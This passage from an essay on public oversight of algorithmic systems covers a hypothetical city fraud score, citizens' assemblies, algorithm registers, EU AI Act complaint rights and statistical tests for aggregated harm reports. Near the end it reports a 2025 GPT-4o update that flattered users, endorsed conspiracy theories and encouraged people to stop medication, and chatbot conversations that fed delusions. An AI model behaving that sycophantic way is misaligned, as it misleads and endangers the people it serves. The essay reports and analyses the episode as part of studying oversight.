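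This close reading shows that Allegheny's FAQ reports engagement that the county has already done, while Oakland's ordinance requires consultation before the council can act. Pandey and Saxena argue that Oakland partly escapes the trap for that reason.

The method has limits, several of which the paper acknowledges. All three cases are American and were chosen because they differ, so the study can't show how common the trap is. Disagreements over coding were settled by discussion, and the paper reports no measure of how often the coders agreed. Deciding what a document "leaves out" also takes judgment, since no record contains everything.

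The Detroit case is weaker than they suggest. Their source for the 2020 council hearing is a report by the local radio station WDET rather than the council's minutes, and it quotes Tawana Petty's charge of racial bias directly. Her objection was therefore recorded, and councillors heard it but voted the other way. The failure was not that a form left out her objection, so a better form would not have changed the vote. Allegheny fits the theory much better, because the official documents there contain no trace of the objection about poverty.

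Pandey and Saxena also claim that repeatedly asking people for their views without responding is itself harmful, because it wears down their ability to act politically. Their main evidence is Petty's remark that she was "beyond exhausted" after years of campaigning. The claim is plausible, but one person's remark can't establish how common or serious the harm is.

The paper states what would prove it wrong: a single case in which well-designed participation made a public agency truly accountable for a system in use, without any outside legal authority. It found no such case in the research it reviewed. Amsterdam does not qualify either, because the city listened to its claimants' council and then stopped for its own reasons.

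### One objection in a Participation Ledger

Better records could keep objections from getting lost. Mushkani (2026), in *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation*, proposes a Participation Ledger, a digital record that links what people contributed to what the developers changed. Each entry lists who contributed, in what role, what use of the contribution they agreed to, and how they are paid. Later entries record the resulting change and a test that anyone with access can repeat on future versions of the system. Earlier entries carry digital fingerprints so that later alterations or deletions would be noticeable.

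Mushkani illustrates this with an AI tool that draws pictures of proposed public spaces. At a workshop, participants notice that its pictures of a waterfront promenade leave out continuous paths for wheelchairs. A steward, who acts for the community, records the objection in the ledger. The developers change the tool's instructions and add a rule requiring ramps and continuous paths. They also create a test from a fixed set of requests, with a scoring guide that the participants wrote.

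The next version of the tool passes the test, but a later update fails it. The steward then issues a "capability voucher", which pauses the drawing function until the developers fix the fault and the tool passes again. The people who contributed the test receive credit for catching the fault, and the organisation can convert that credit into payment.

A complaint about the fraud score could follow the same route. Suppose the score flags 20 of 960 honest applicants who have recently moved. Those flagged complain, the engineers stop counting recent address mismatches, and the number falls to 4. The agency then adds a test that the score fails if it flags more than 5 of those 960 files. A year later the agency retrains the score, the new version flags 15, and a claimants' organisation acting as steward pauses it. The test would catch this fault without the council having to review every yearly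 version, and before it caused claimants to miss rent again.

Mushkani examined the public documents of four urban AI projects that had made serious efforts at participation, including some of his own. None fully documented how particular contributions had led to particular changes, and only one gave clear terms for paying participants.

Nobody has yet used the ledger in a working public system. Mushkani has shown that its format can hold the necessary information, but not that agencies would fill it in honestly or obey a voucher. A developer could record a change and leave out the complaint that prompted it. A voucher also works only where the organisation has agreed to honour it or a contract requires it to. Claimants who depend on the agency for their income may not want a permanent record of their criticism. They can use pseudonyms, which protects them but makes it harder for an auditor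 to confirm that real claimants took part.

A claimant who says that the city shouldn't score people at all is harder to accommodate. The ledger can record her exact words, which is better than reducing them to "concern about transparency". But the next steps are a change to the system and a test that the system can pass, and no version of the score could satisfy an objection to scoring itself. In Mushkani's example, the pause ends once the developers have fixed the fault. The claimant's objection has no such fix, so it would remain in the ledger without a corresponding change or test.

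Better records therefore address the critique when a developer can meet an objection by changing the system, but they largely repeat the problem when people demand that the system not be used. Pandey and Saxena argue much the same about audit logs in general, saying that more detailed records can filter out the same objections more precisely. Mushkani concedes that organisations might concentrate on filling in fields instead of sharing power. The ledger could accommodate a refusal if the steward had the right to pause a system without naming a test it must pass to restart. That right would have to come from a law or a contract, since an agency is unlikely to grant it voluntarily.

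Records can still help modestly with refusals, and Pandey and Saxena want agencies to publicly document demands that a system not be deployed. An assessment form could include questions about who opposed using the system, what reasons they gave, and why the agency disagreed. The agency could still go ahead, but it would have to give claimants an answer that a councillor or journalist could read and challenge. European cities could add these questions without waiting for the AI Office to include them in its template. Gill-Pedro, a legal scholar at Lund University, argues that a public authority's decision to assess more than Article 27 requires, or not to use AI at all, falls outside the scope of EU law, so a vendor could not use that law to challenge it.

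## Citizens' assemblies and standing panels

Consultation mostly reaches people who already deal with an agency or have strong views about its plans. A citizens' assembly aims to reach everyone else as well. An organiser chooses residents by lot, gives them evidence and several days to study a question, and asks them to agree on recommendations. One Project's *How to Make AI* recounts how such assemblies helped Ireland end long deadlocks over marriage equality and abortion. In 2026 a county in Washington State held one on its own use of AI.

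### How an assembly works

The lottery has two stages. If the city wanted an assembly of 40 people on its fraud score, it might send invitations to 10,000 randomly chosen addresses and get 400 volunteers. Because volunteers are seldom representative, the organiser uses quotas when drawing the 40 members. If under-35s made up 30% of residents but only 15% of volunteers, they would still get 12 of the 40 seats. Each of the 60 young volunteers would then have a one in five chance of a place, compared with about one in twelve for the others.

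Quotas correct only for what the organiser measures, usually age, gender, ethnicity and district, and not for distrust of government, which may stop people from answering the invitation letter.

Members then hear from and question experts and groups with a stake in the issue. Facilitators move people between small groups so that confident speakers do not dominate. The groups draft proposals, comment on one another's, and vote on the final versions. The sponsor, the public body that called the assembly, then replies. Sponsors can usually reject any proposal, so most assemblies are consultations, though far more thorough than a survey.

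Polls give only a broad idea of how the public may judge different proposals, as Frazier (2026) notes in *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance*. If a pollster asked whether the city should use AI to catch benefit fraud, many residents would probably say yes. They might answer differently after learning that 19 in 20 people with high fraud-risk scores are honest, and after talking to a claimant who missed her rent. An assembly can supply this kind of considered judgment.

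Members of a citizens' assembly also have different incentives from politicians. Claudia Chwalisz, who founded the organisation DemNext, says in Denizen's *Citizens Assemblies* that people chosen by lot cannot be thinking about re-election, so they have no campaign to fund. But voters cannot remove them, which is a reason to let elected bodies make the final decision.

*What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that assemblies are well placed to set values and acceptable risks in advance, and to review afterwards whether institutions respected them. They are poorly suited to diagnosing a technical fault, which takes speed, specialist knowledge and sometimes information that is dangerous to share. In an emergency they would meet too late to choose a response, but they could set limits beforehand. Oakland's residents, for instance,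 could have decided whether a large demonstration justifies police using unapproved technology.

The same division applies to the fraud score. Forty residents can decide how many honest applicants the city may delay to catch one fraud, but they cannot monitor the score from day to day. If a retrained version starts flagging people who have moved house, the assembly will probably have disbanded months earlier.

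### Snohomish County

Snohomish County, north of Seattle, has more than 870,000 residents. According to The Herald's *Help the county write rules for AI’s robots* (2026), its council voted 3–1 in 2025 to hold a civic assembly, the common American name for a citizens' assembly. Journalists had found that officials in two Washington cities were using ChatGPT to answer residents' emails and draft policy. Those reports helped prompt the assembly, according to KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026).

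Civic Genius, part of the nonprofit National Civic League, organised the assembly with money from five foundations. It posted 15,000 invitations and delivered about 250 more by hand to social service organisations and care providers, partly to reach people without a permanent address. Barrett and Greene's *A New Way to Hear From the Public* explains why accounts differ on the number of members: Civic Genius recruited 40 people, 32 came on the first day, and 29 took part in the final recommendations. A group balanced by quotas at 40 members may no longer be balanced at 29, particularly if those who dropped out had the least free time. Members received $500 for about 40 hours, or $12.50 an hour, and the organisers provided childcare.

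The assembly met over three weekends in May and June 2026. Members first heard from specialists in technology, law and government, then studied a list of the AI tools the county already used. These included licence-plate cameras and Cora, a tool that helps emergency operators decide what to ask callers. Several members were surprised at how much the county had adopted without asking residents. On the second weekend they acted out scenes, including one in which a caller reporting a heart attack couldn't get across to an automated operator how serious it was.

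One group proposed that the county stop using any system with an error rate above 15%, while others preferred a limit closer to 5%. An assembly is a good place to decide how many mistakes to tolerate, but members would need technical help to judge whether an overall error rate is the right measure. Only 100 of the city's 10,000 benefit applications are fraudulent, so a fraud detection system that never flagged anybody would be wrong just 1% of the time and would meet either limit without catching any fraud.

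Sanford (2026) reports in *Citizens work together to come up with their county's AI policies* that members passed 35 of more than 50 proposals, each of which needed 80% support in an anonymous vote. Other proposals with majority support went into a separate category of the final report. One of these, which called for the county to use AI as a tool for employees and not to replace whole departments or types of job, got 79%. That is 23 votes if all 29 members voted, one short of the threshold.

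The one unanimous recommendation was that the county use AI only where, all things considered, it is the best solution to a problem. Members also wanted people to make all final decisions, staff to disclose when they use AI to answer emails, and residents to have legal recourse if their data leaks. They asked that the county audit riskier systems more often. When an algorithm's output harms a resident, they wanted an employee to check it by hand and offer a way to appeal.

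Manual checking is oversight by individuals, and the evidence on human reviewers suggests that it often fails. The assembly's members also proposed a "human oversight board" of independent technical experts, community members and county employees. Mhindra Lukka, one of the members, told KNKX that the board should classify each system by risk and plan audits and reports. The board would therefore do continuing work that an assembly cannot do.

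### The county's response

Members were due to present their report to the county council on 8 July 2026. The council recognised their work that month (Richmond, 2026, *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly’s work on AI*), but this recognition does not commit it to anything. The Herald had written in January that the council would be expected to explain which proposals it did and did not plan to carry out, and why.

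By early December there were no reports that the council had given that explanation or adopted any of the recommendations. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*, the notice for a November event with the two councillors who had championed the assembly, mentions the 35 recommendations but no law or policy based on them. "35 adopted" therefore refers to recommendations adopted by the assembly, not by the county. Five months is a short time to legislate, and the council may still act. Jared Mead, one of the two councillors, told Sanford that the council probably couldn't adopt everything, but that he would be disappointed if it filed the proposals away.

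FIDE North America, an outside group, is to evaluate the process, according to the National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly*. The most useful measure would be how many of the 35 recommendations change what county staff do.

### Proposals for the whole world

A county can make rules for its own staff, but not for the companies that build the most powerful models. *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023) is an early argument for using randomly selected citizens to govern AI as a whole. Hélène Landemore is a political theorist at Yale, and Audrey Tang was Taiwan's first digital minister.

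The Citizens' Track on AI Governance is a campaign to connect local assemblies with international negotiations. Its white paper came out on 6 July 2026, as the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance opened, according to the University of Sheffield's *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN* (2026). In a summary, *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, Davies asks leaders to create "docking points", places in international meetings where governments hear and consider assemblies' conclusions. Funders would pay for community assemblies and for the institutions that link them to global meetings. If assemblies in twenty countries all recommended that people should know when they are talking to a machine, as Snohomish's did, a docking point would put that recommendation in front of diplomats but would not oblige them to act on it.

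The campaign's next target is the 2027 AI summit in Geneva. *Citizens' Track on AI Governance* (Davies, 2026) describes a workshop on practical steps towards it, which the campaign organised with the Global Citizens' Assembly and others. A forerunner of that assembly brought 100 people together online in 2021 to discuss climate change. Nobody has a list of the world's residents, so the organisers drew 100 locations by lot, giving populous areas a better chance, and local groups then recruited candidates in each. In September 2024, the nonprofit Connected by Data and the ISWE Foundation published an options paper with five possible designs for a global assembly on AI, according to Longterm Wiki's *Global Citizens Assembly on AI*.

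Landemore fears that a full global process would take too long. Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (August 2026) proposes starting with a consultation in which AI companies use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what AI should and should never do. A draft could be ready within months. People would then correct it by deliberating with each other online, with AI facilitators, and local and national assemblies would lead up to a global assembly that could replace the draft.

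Landemore concedes that chatbot users are not representative of humanity and that the models that summarise their answers have values of their own. She cites an Economist investigation that compared 25 leading models with a survey of people in 88 countries and found that the models often held more extreme values than the average respondent. Letting AI companies summarise what the public wants from them also creates a conflict of interest. Landemore's safeguard is that later stages can overrule the first, but she thinks time may run out before they happen.

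The following month, in the essay *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) and Tang argued for an assembly on how fast the most advanced AI should develop. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had just called for a slower pace. Landemore and Tang say neither companies nor governments can simply agree to slow down, because each fears that its rivals will race ahead.

They compare the situation to a stag hunt, a game in which hunters catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, but any one of them can leave to catch a hare. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a shared slowdown is worth 10 to each of two rivals, racing is worth 4 whatever the other does, and slowing down alone is worth nothing. Each rival then does better by slowing down if it thinks the other is more than 40% likely to do the same. If both are that confident, they can slow down without a world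 government forcing them to.

According to Landemore and Tang, this confidence requires verification and a witness whom all sides believe. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. But the companies engage those evaluators and set the risk thresholds themselves, so the arrangement can't reassure a rival government. They propose as the witness a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both the companies and national governments.

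Much depends on whether the race is a stag hunt. If a government would rather win alone than slow down together, racing is its best choice whatever its rival does, and reassurance will not change that. Landemore and Tang reply that a temporary lead might ruin everyone, including the leader, but a government that doubts the danger will not see the outcomes that way. An assembly would also need evaluators to tell it whether a company was keeping to the agreed pace. Its independence would be hard to secure, because Washington and Beijing could each prevent their own residents from taking part or speaking freely.

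### Taiwan's assembly on scam advertisements

Tang's confidence in the method comes partly from its use in Taiwan, where fraudsters were using fake videos of celebrities in online investment advertisements. In March 2024 the digital ministry, which Tang then led, sent text messages to 200,000 randomly chosen phone numbers. It chose 447 volunteers who reflected the population, and they discussed remedies online in groups of about ten. They favoured making platforms verify who pays for an advertisement and share liability for victims' losses. Taiwan's parliament passed an anti-fraud law with both measures that July.

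Tang argues that the exercise shows ordinary people can settle a dispute over technology quickly, and that a government can regulate advertisers' identity without censoring what people say. The process was impressively fast compared with Snohomish, but the conditions were easier. The ministry that called the assembly also wanted a law, and few voters would oppose action against fraudsters. The case is weaker evidence of what happens when an assembly asks a government to give up something it wants, such as a fraud score.

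### What became of the companies' experiments

AI companies have also sought public input. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project gathered principles from about 1,000 Americans and trained a model on them. In some areas, this model gave less biased answers than the standard one. OpenAI paid ten teams the same year to develop ways of collecting public views. Meta held discussions on generative AI in 2023 and 2024, each with more than 1,000 people from several countries.

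None of these became a permanent part of how the companies make decisions. Landemore, who advised OpenAI's programme, writes that it fell far short of what the company's reach could support. A small team at Anthropic wrote the new constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, with help from Claude and a few outside experts but not from the public. Alice Siu works at the Stanford laboratory that helped Meta run an earlier forum. Her *Let the Public Govern AI* (2025) still describes the rules for AI as the work of small groups behind closed doors.

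### Objections to assemblies

A sponsor can steer an assembly by choosing the question. In Snohomish, the environmental effects of data centres were off the agenda because the sponsor had asked only about AI in county services. Jessica Rhodes and other members wanted to discuss them, and Rhodes complained that facilitators kept returning to the set topic. The director of Civic Genius replied that they had to focus on what the county controls directly. But the county evidently had some control over data centres, because its council imposed an emergency pause on their development in June, as Richmond (2026) reports in *Snohomish County Council approves emergency data center moratorium*. Members wrote environmental recommendations in their own time, and the facilitators eventually accepted them as an appendix.

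Control over witnesses matters as much. No county employee addressed the assembly, although its members were writing rules for county employees. A spokeswoman said the county executive kept staff away to protect the independence of the process. The concern is reasonable, but members could have questioned staff without taking instructions from them. An assembly on the fraud score would learn little if the benefits agency could decline to explain how it set the threshold.

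Sponsors can also ignore the results. France's climate convention of 150 residents produced 149 proposals in 2020. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, which argues for wider use of selection by lot, puts the share that is now policy at more than 60%. But when the members met again in 2021 to judge the government's response, they gave it an average of 3.3 out of 10. The two assessments differ partly because the members made theirs earlier, and partly because a proposal can be counted as adopted even if the law contains a much weaker version. A sponsor should therefore respond to each proposal individually.

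Residents chosen by lot are seldom the people a system affects, which is the most important objection to using them for public oversight. If one resident in twenty claims benefits, a random group of 29 has a 23% chance of including no claimants. Drawing the whole panel from claimants or reserving seats for them, say 10 of 40, would solve this, but either choice weakens the panel's claim to represent the city. Reserved seats seem the better compromise for a fraud score, because taxpayers also have a stake in it and ten claimants are enough to put one or two in every small group.

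### East Belgium's permanent council

The German-speaking Community of Belgium, a self-governing region of about 80,000 people, has gone furthest in making assemblies permanent. In 2019 its parliament created a citizens' council of 24 members, who serve for 18 months. The council draws them by lot from people who have already sat in an assembly, and replaces a third every six months. This rotation resembles the limited mandates Laux recommends for overseers, and always leaves experienced members to teach the new ones.

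The council chooses the questions. The parliament, the government or any 100 residents can suggest one, but it must fall within the region's powers. The council then calls an assembly of 25 to 50 residents, chosen by lot with quotas, who meet at least three times. The first assembly dealt with care for the sick and elderly, and later ones with inclusive schooling and housing.

Follow-up starts when the assembly presents its recommendations to a parliamentary committee in a public meeting. The committee and the responsible minister must then state whether and how they will carry out each one, and give reasons for any they reject. They discuss this reply with the assembly's members at a second public meeting. A third meeting within a year covers what the government has done, and the council tracks progress in between.

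| | Snohomish County | East Belgium |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the question | The county council and the organiser | The citizens' council |
| How long it lasts | Three weekends | Permanent council; a new assembly for each question |
| What reply the sponsor owes | An expected explanation | A reasoned answer to each recommendation |
| Who checks what follows | Nobody yet; members proposed an oversight board | The citizens' council, with a public meeting within a year |

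These rules address the complaints about agendas and one-off events fairly well, and they make it awkward to ignore recommendations. They do less for the people most affected, since the members of the council and its assemblies still come from the general population. They also do not create binding power, because the parliament can refuse any recommendation if it explains why. The region is also small, and its parliament set up the council willingly. A government that resented the arrangement could reject every recommendation with a polite explanation.

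The city could use the same design for its fraud score without asking residents to watch it every day. An assembly would set the acceptable number of false alarms, and an oversight board like the one proposed in Snohomish would check the score against that limit. The standing council would call a new assembly if the board reported a problem or the city wanted to retrain the score on different data. A claimant who thinks the city shouldn't score people at all could collect 100 signatures and ask the council to put that question to an assembly. If the assembly agreed with her, the city could still keep the score, but it would have to explain its decision publicly and answer for it again within a year.

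## Complaints, public registers and community audits after deployment

A citizens' assembly can decide how many false alarms a city should tolerate, but nobody can be sure in advance whom those alarms will affect. Suppose the city's fraud score wrongly flags a cleaner whose hours and income change every week. For the city to correct the score, she has to learn that it played a part in her case and report the mistake. Somebody then has to combine her report with others, investigate the pattern, and change or stop the system, and the process can fail at any of these steps.

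### Finding out about the system

The letter telling the cleaner that her payment is held may not mention a score. She could look in an algorithm register, a public list of the algorithms an authority uses, with their purposes and safeguards. Amsterdam and Helsinki launched the first registers together in 2020 to show residents where and how each city uses algorithms, according to the news site Silicon Canals. Both registers describe systems in a standard format and accept feedback, Mushkani notes. The City of Amsterdam (2021) describes giving feedback as a way to take part in building its algorithms, but the city decides what to do with the feedback, so this amounts to consultation.

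The Netherlands now also has a national register, the Algorithm Register. By April 2026 more than 500 public bodies had published over 1,300 algorithms in it, according to Digital Government's *How Amsterdam helped shape Algorithm Register’s success* (2026), and in May it listed 1,424. These totals don't show what share of algorithms in use the register covers, and an entry can cover more than one system. One of Amsterdam's entries covers several kinds of image recognition, including software that detects waste. The impact assessment field in that entry is blank.

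Bits of Freedom (2025), a Dutch digital rights group, examined the country's ten largest municipalities and requested their impact assessments under freedom of information law. All but two missed the legal deadline for deciding on the request. The group concluded that municipalities still provide too little information about their algorithms. Such delays are a more urgent problem for the cleaner, who has rent due this month, than for a campaign group.

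The United Kingdom has a national standard for such records. It covers algorithmic tools that significantly influence decisions or interact with the public, according to a minister's answer reprinted in Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026). Data in government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) counted 59 records in May 2025. Tesseract Academy's *Algorithmic transparency corpus* counted 136 from 73 public bodies by August 2026. According to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, the standard is mandatory for central departments and some of the bodies attached to them, but only recommended for everyone else. A British council could therefore use a fraud score without publishing a record.

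Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* lists a March 2026 evaluation of how well the British records increase public understanding and trust. For oversight, a more useful measure would be how many people have learned from a record that a tool affected their own case. To learn this, the cleaner would have to suspect that an algorithm was involved, know about the register and recognise from a general description that the tool applied to her held payment. A line in her letter that named the score and linked to its register entry would help her more. Article 26 of the AI Act will require deployers to tell people about such systems, but not until December 2027 at the earliest for a fraud score.

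### Explanations and complaints

Once the cleaner knows about the score, she needs to know how it affected her. Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of a system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The European Commission's *Article 86* limits this right to decisions that a deployer based on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III and that have legal or similarly significant effects. The person must also believe that the decision harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. Critical infrastructure is exempt, and other laws can restrict the right.

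Article 86 also applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. The Court of Justice has recognised a right to an explanation of automated decisions under the GDPR, and an article published by AlgoSoc argues that this will limit the practical effect of Article 86. Article 86 may matter most in cases like the cleaner's, where a caseworker bases the decision on a score and the agency can argue that the GDPR's rules on solely automated decisions don't apply.

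Article 85 lets any person or organisation with grounds to suspect a breach of the Act complain to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces it. A claimants' organisation can therefore complain in its own name without its members having to identify themselves. According to the text in EdLaw's *Remedies and penalties*, the authority must take complaints "into account" and handle them under its own procedures. Article 85 sets no deadline and doesn't entitle the complainant to a finding.

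The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that people can hardly complain about a breach they have no way to recognise. It proposes that people first request an explanation, then complain if the answer suggests a breach, such as a lack of effective human oversight. It also wants deployers to explain significant decisions without waiting for a request, and to give reasons promptly if they refuse to explain. These would be sensible additions, but an explanation of one decision can't reveal a pattern. The cleaner might learn that her variable income raised her score, but not how often this had happened to other honest people.

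Companies sometimes cite trade secrets to avoid explaining a score. In a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, an automated assessment had rated a woman too unreliable for a phone contract, and the company refused to give her the details. BEUC recounts that the Court of Justice required a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles behind her result. If a company still claims secrecy, it must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing rights and decides whether the person who was scored may see it.

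Both articles of the AI Act have applied since 2 August 2026, the general application date given in EdLaw's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main duties for high-risk systems but left these articles unchanged. However, Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk don't apply until 2 December 2027. The amended text doesn't settle whether Article 86 can apply to those systems before then. An agency could argue that it has no high-risk system to explain until that date, and a claimant could reply that legislators would have postponed Article 86 too if they had wanted that result.

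Complaints under Article 85 have a similar problem, because most of the duties that an agency might breach by using a fraud score also start in December 2027, or possibly as late as August 2030 for a score already in use. Until then, claimants will have to rely mainly on the GDPR.

### From individual reports to collective evidence

The cleaner's complaint might succeed without changing the score. An office that deals with complaints one at a time can correct every error it hears about and never notice what the errors have in common. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, for example, passes complaints about banks to the banks, which must respond. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, know of no enforcement or legislation that grew out of patterns in these complaints, although academics have found worrying trends in them.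 By contrast, the US government uses its Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) to look for side effects that people report unusually often after a particular vaccine.

Dai and colleagues propose a reporting system for AI similar to VAERS, the US system for reporting health problems after vaccination. Affected people would report their experiences with one specific AI system, an administrator would combine the reports over time, and certain patterns would trigger action. Existing AI incident databases mostly collect news stories about many different systems, so fifty entries may reveal little about any one of them.

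The statistical method comes from an earlier paper, *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025), which compares a group's share of the reports with its share of all the people subject to the system. Suppose 1,000 of the city's 10,000 applicants have irregular incomes, and the agency has received 50 reports of wrong flags, 20 of them from this group. If the score were equally accurate for everyone and everyone were equally likely to report a mistake, about 5 reports would come from the group. The chance of 20 or more would be about one in 42 million.

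In practice the agency would check the totals after each report and for many groups, which makes a false alarm more likely. The researchers' tests allow for both. For each group, they test whether its share of the reports is more than β times its share of the population, μ₀, where the administrator chooses β. One of the tests works like a series of bets. An imaginary gambler starts with $1 and bets that the next report will come from the group. Each report multiplies her money by

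1 + λ(x − βμ₀)

Here x is 1 if the report comes from the group and 0 otherwise, and λ, a number from 0 to 1, sets the size of her bet. If the group's true share of reports is no higher than βμ₀, she cannot expect to make money, and her chance of ever turning $1 into $100 is at most one in a hundred. An agency that watched ten groups and raised an alarm whenever a gambler reached $100 would therefore have at most a 10% chance of ever raising a false alarm.

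With β = 1 and the largest bet, each report from someone with an irregular income multiplies the money by 1.9, and every other report multiplies it by 0.9. After 20 reports from the group and 30 from other applicants, the gambler has about $15,900. With β = 2, the factors are 1.8 and 0.8, and she finishes with $158, still enough for an alarm. With β = 2.5, she finishes with only $13. The agency could conclude that the group sends more than twice its share of reports, but the evidence for 2.5 times is too weak. Dai and colleagues adjust the bet as reports arrive, so their test would give somewhat different amounts.

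### Sixfold errors or sixfold reporting

An alarm does not explain why a group is over-represented. In the city, 2% of applicants with irregular incomes reported a wrong flag, compared with 0.33% of the others, a sixfold difference. The score might be wrong about them six times as often, or they might be six times as likely to report a mistake. Both explanations fit the 50 reports exactly:

| | Unequal errors | Unequal reporting |
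|---|---|---|
| Wrongly flagged, irregular incomes | 80 of 1,000 (8%) | 40 of 1,000 (4%) |
| Wrongly flagged, other applicants | 120 of 9,000 (1.3%) | 360 of 9,000 (4%) |
| Share who report it, irregular incomes | 25% | 50% |
| Share who report it, other applicants | 25% | 8.3% |
| Reports received | 20 and 30 | 20 and 30 |

A combination, such as twice the error rate and three times the reporting rate, would also fit. Collecting more reports would not show which explanation is correct, because they all predict the same proportions.

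Checking a random sample of applicants, rather than relying on complaints, would show whether the groups differ in error rates or only in reporting rates. Suppose investigators rechecked 500 randomly chosen applicants with irregular incomes and 500 others. If the error rates differ, they would find about 40 wrong flags in the first sample and 7 in the second. If only the reporting rates differ, they would find about 20 in each. They could also measure the reporting rates directly by asking the wrongly flagged people whether they had reported the mistake.

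Without such a sample, the agency has to make an assumption about reporting. Dai and colleagues prove that if a group's share of reports is at least β times its share of the population, and its members file at most b times as many reports per case of harm as the average, their risk of harm is at least β/b times the average. If the agency could be confident that b was no higher than 1.25, an alarm at β = 2 would mean that people with irregular incomes faced at least 1.6 times the average risk.

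In the table's unequal-reporting case, however, b is 4, because people with irregular incomes report half of the errors that affect them, while applicants as a whole report one in eight. The group makes up 10% of applicants but sends 40% of reports, four times its share. Dividing this by b gives 1, which means no extra risk. b is 4 rather than 6 because the formula compares the group with all applicants, including its own members.

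### Tests on vaccines and mortgages

Dai and colleagues tried their tests on VAERS reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after covid-19 vaccination. They divided people into 29 groups by sex and age. With β = 2, the betting test would have raised an alarm about men aged 18 to 29 on 23 March 2021, after 61 reports, and about boys aged 12 to 17 on 8 May, after 241. Later studies confirmed that young men were the worst-affected group. The conditions were favourable, because the researchers already knew which side effect to look for, and health professionals and manufacturers have to file some of the reports.

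The mortgage test was more like the fraud score problem. Dai and colleagues used 2019 applications to three of the largest American lenders and looked for groups that the lenders often refused despite healthy levels of debt. Nobody had collected complaints, so the researchers simulated them. When people with healthy finances were the most likely to report a refusal, the betting test with β = 1.2 needed 638 reports on average, and the first group it identified faced 1.70 times the average risk. When those people were the least likely to report, the test needed 403 reports, and the group's risk was 1.65 times the average.

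A faster test, based on simple counts, performed poorly when reports were misleading. At β = 1.6, it raised its first alarm after 271 reports on average, and the groups it flagged had only 1.05 times the average risk. Misleading reports can thus trigger an alarm sooner and flag people who have suffered hardly more than anyone else.

The tests also need information that reporters may not supply. If the city's form doesn't ask about income, nobody can count the reports from people with irregular incomes. When two groups are harmed equally, the tests tend to detect the harm to the larger group first and may take much longer to detect it in a small minority.

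### False reports and missing ones

Opponents of the score could flood the reporting page, as crowds sometimes do with online reviews. Dai and colleagues treat this as a serious concern in their paper on aggregated reporting and suggest verifying some reports. The agency could ask for a case number and have a random selection of files rechecked, but somebody independent should do the checking because the agency has a reason to dismiss complaints.

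Verifying reports is less useful when honest people coordinate their reporting. Suppose a claimants' organisation urges its members with irregular incomes to report every mistake. All their reports may be true, but the group will still look worse treated than it is. The organisation has done nothing wrong, and its campaign may have exposed real errors, but the agency can't use the group's share of reports to measure its share of the harm.

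Underreporting is harder to detect. Dai and colleagues mention two causes: reporting is too much work, and people don't know they can do it. Fear of the agency may be a third, since someone with irregular earnings might reasonably worry that complaining will lead the agency to look at them more closely.

Suppose the score is wrong six times as often for people with irregular incomes, but fear makes them only one-sixth as likely to report it. The 80 wrongly flagged people in this group would send about 3 reports, and the 120 wrongly flagged people outside it would send 30. The group would then send about 10% of the reports, which matches its share of applicants, so the tests would show nothing unusual.

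A low number of complaints is poor evidence that a system treats people fairly, especially when those people depend on the organisation that runs it and may be afraid to report problems. A city could reduce this fear by letting an outside body collect reports and pass on only the totals. It would still need random checks, because some people will not trust the outside body either.

### Audits by users and community groups

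Ordinary users can sometimes investigate a system without any formal scheme. In the third week of April 2025, OpenAI quietly updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. As Dai and colleagues recount, users soon complained online that the new version was annoying and full of bugs. More seriously, it endorsed conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking their medication. Researchers call this behavior sycophancy, a tendency to flatter and agree with users.

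Some users noticed that the model had become worse at quantitative tasks. Others posted conversations in which it agreed that the earth was flat, and some wrote prompts designed to draw out dangerous replies. OpenAI had not identified the problem before release, but it had restored the earlier version by 29 April, about a week after the update. It also published an account of what had gone wrong.

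Nobody organised this audit. Dai and colleagues suggest that likes and reposts crudely combined reports by showing that many people had the same problem. The fault also affected nearly everyone, made for funny or shocking screenshots and was easy to reverse. Around the same time, people on Reddit described relatives whose long conversations with ChatGPT had fed spiritual delusions. National magazines covered their stories, but no comparably quick correction followed. The delusions were probably harder to fix, and the researchers speculate that separate personal stories made the problem look less systematic.

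A fraud score is poorly suited to this kind of audit because claimants never see its output, and a letter about a held payment is unlikely to go viral. Claimants would do better to collect evidence deliberately, as rideshare drivers have with FairFare, a tool that pools data on their pay. Dai and colleagues credit its statistics with helping drivers to organise and directly affecting legislation. The drivers already suspected they were underpaid, but the pooled figures made it much harder to dismiss each driver as an exception.

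A claimants' organisation could similarly ask people to send in their letters, noting what kind of income they have and whether the agency later released the payment. It might find that 20 of 50 wrong flags were for people with irregular incomes. It would need to know how many applicants have such incomes to tell whether this was unusual, and it would need a random sample of files to rule out unequal reporting, but the agency holds both the figures and the files. The city could publish the make-up of its applicants in the score's register entry and let an independent auditor draw the sample.

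The agency could also collect the reports itself. Dai and colleagues describe a hospital system that gathers clinicians' feedback on an AI scribe, software that writes notes of medical appointments. The hospital can warn its staff about common errors and press the vendor to fix them, although it can't change the software. A benefits agency would have similar powers over a score it bought. But the agency might ignore an embarrassing pattern in the reports, while an outside group would at least have a reason to publish it.

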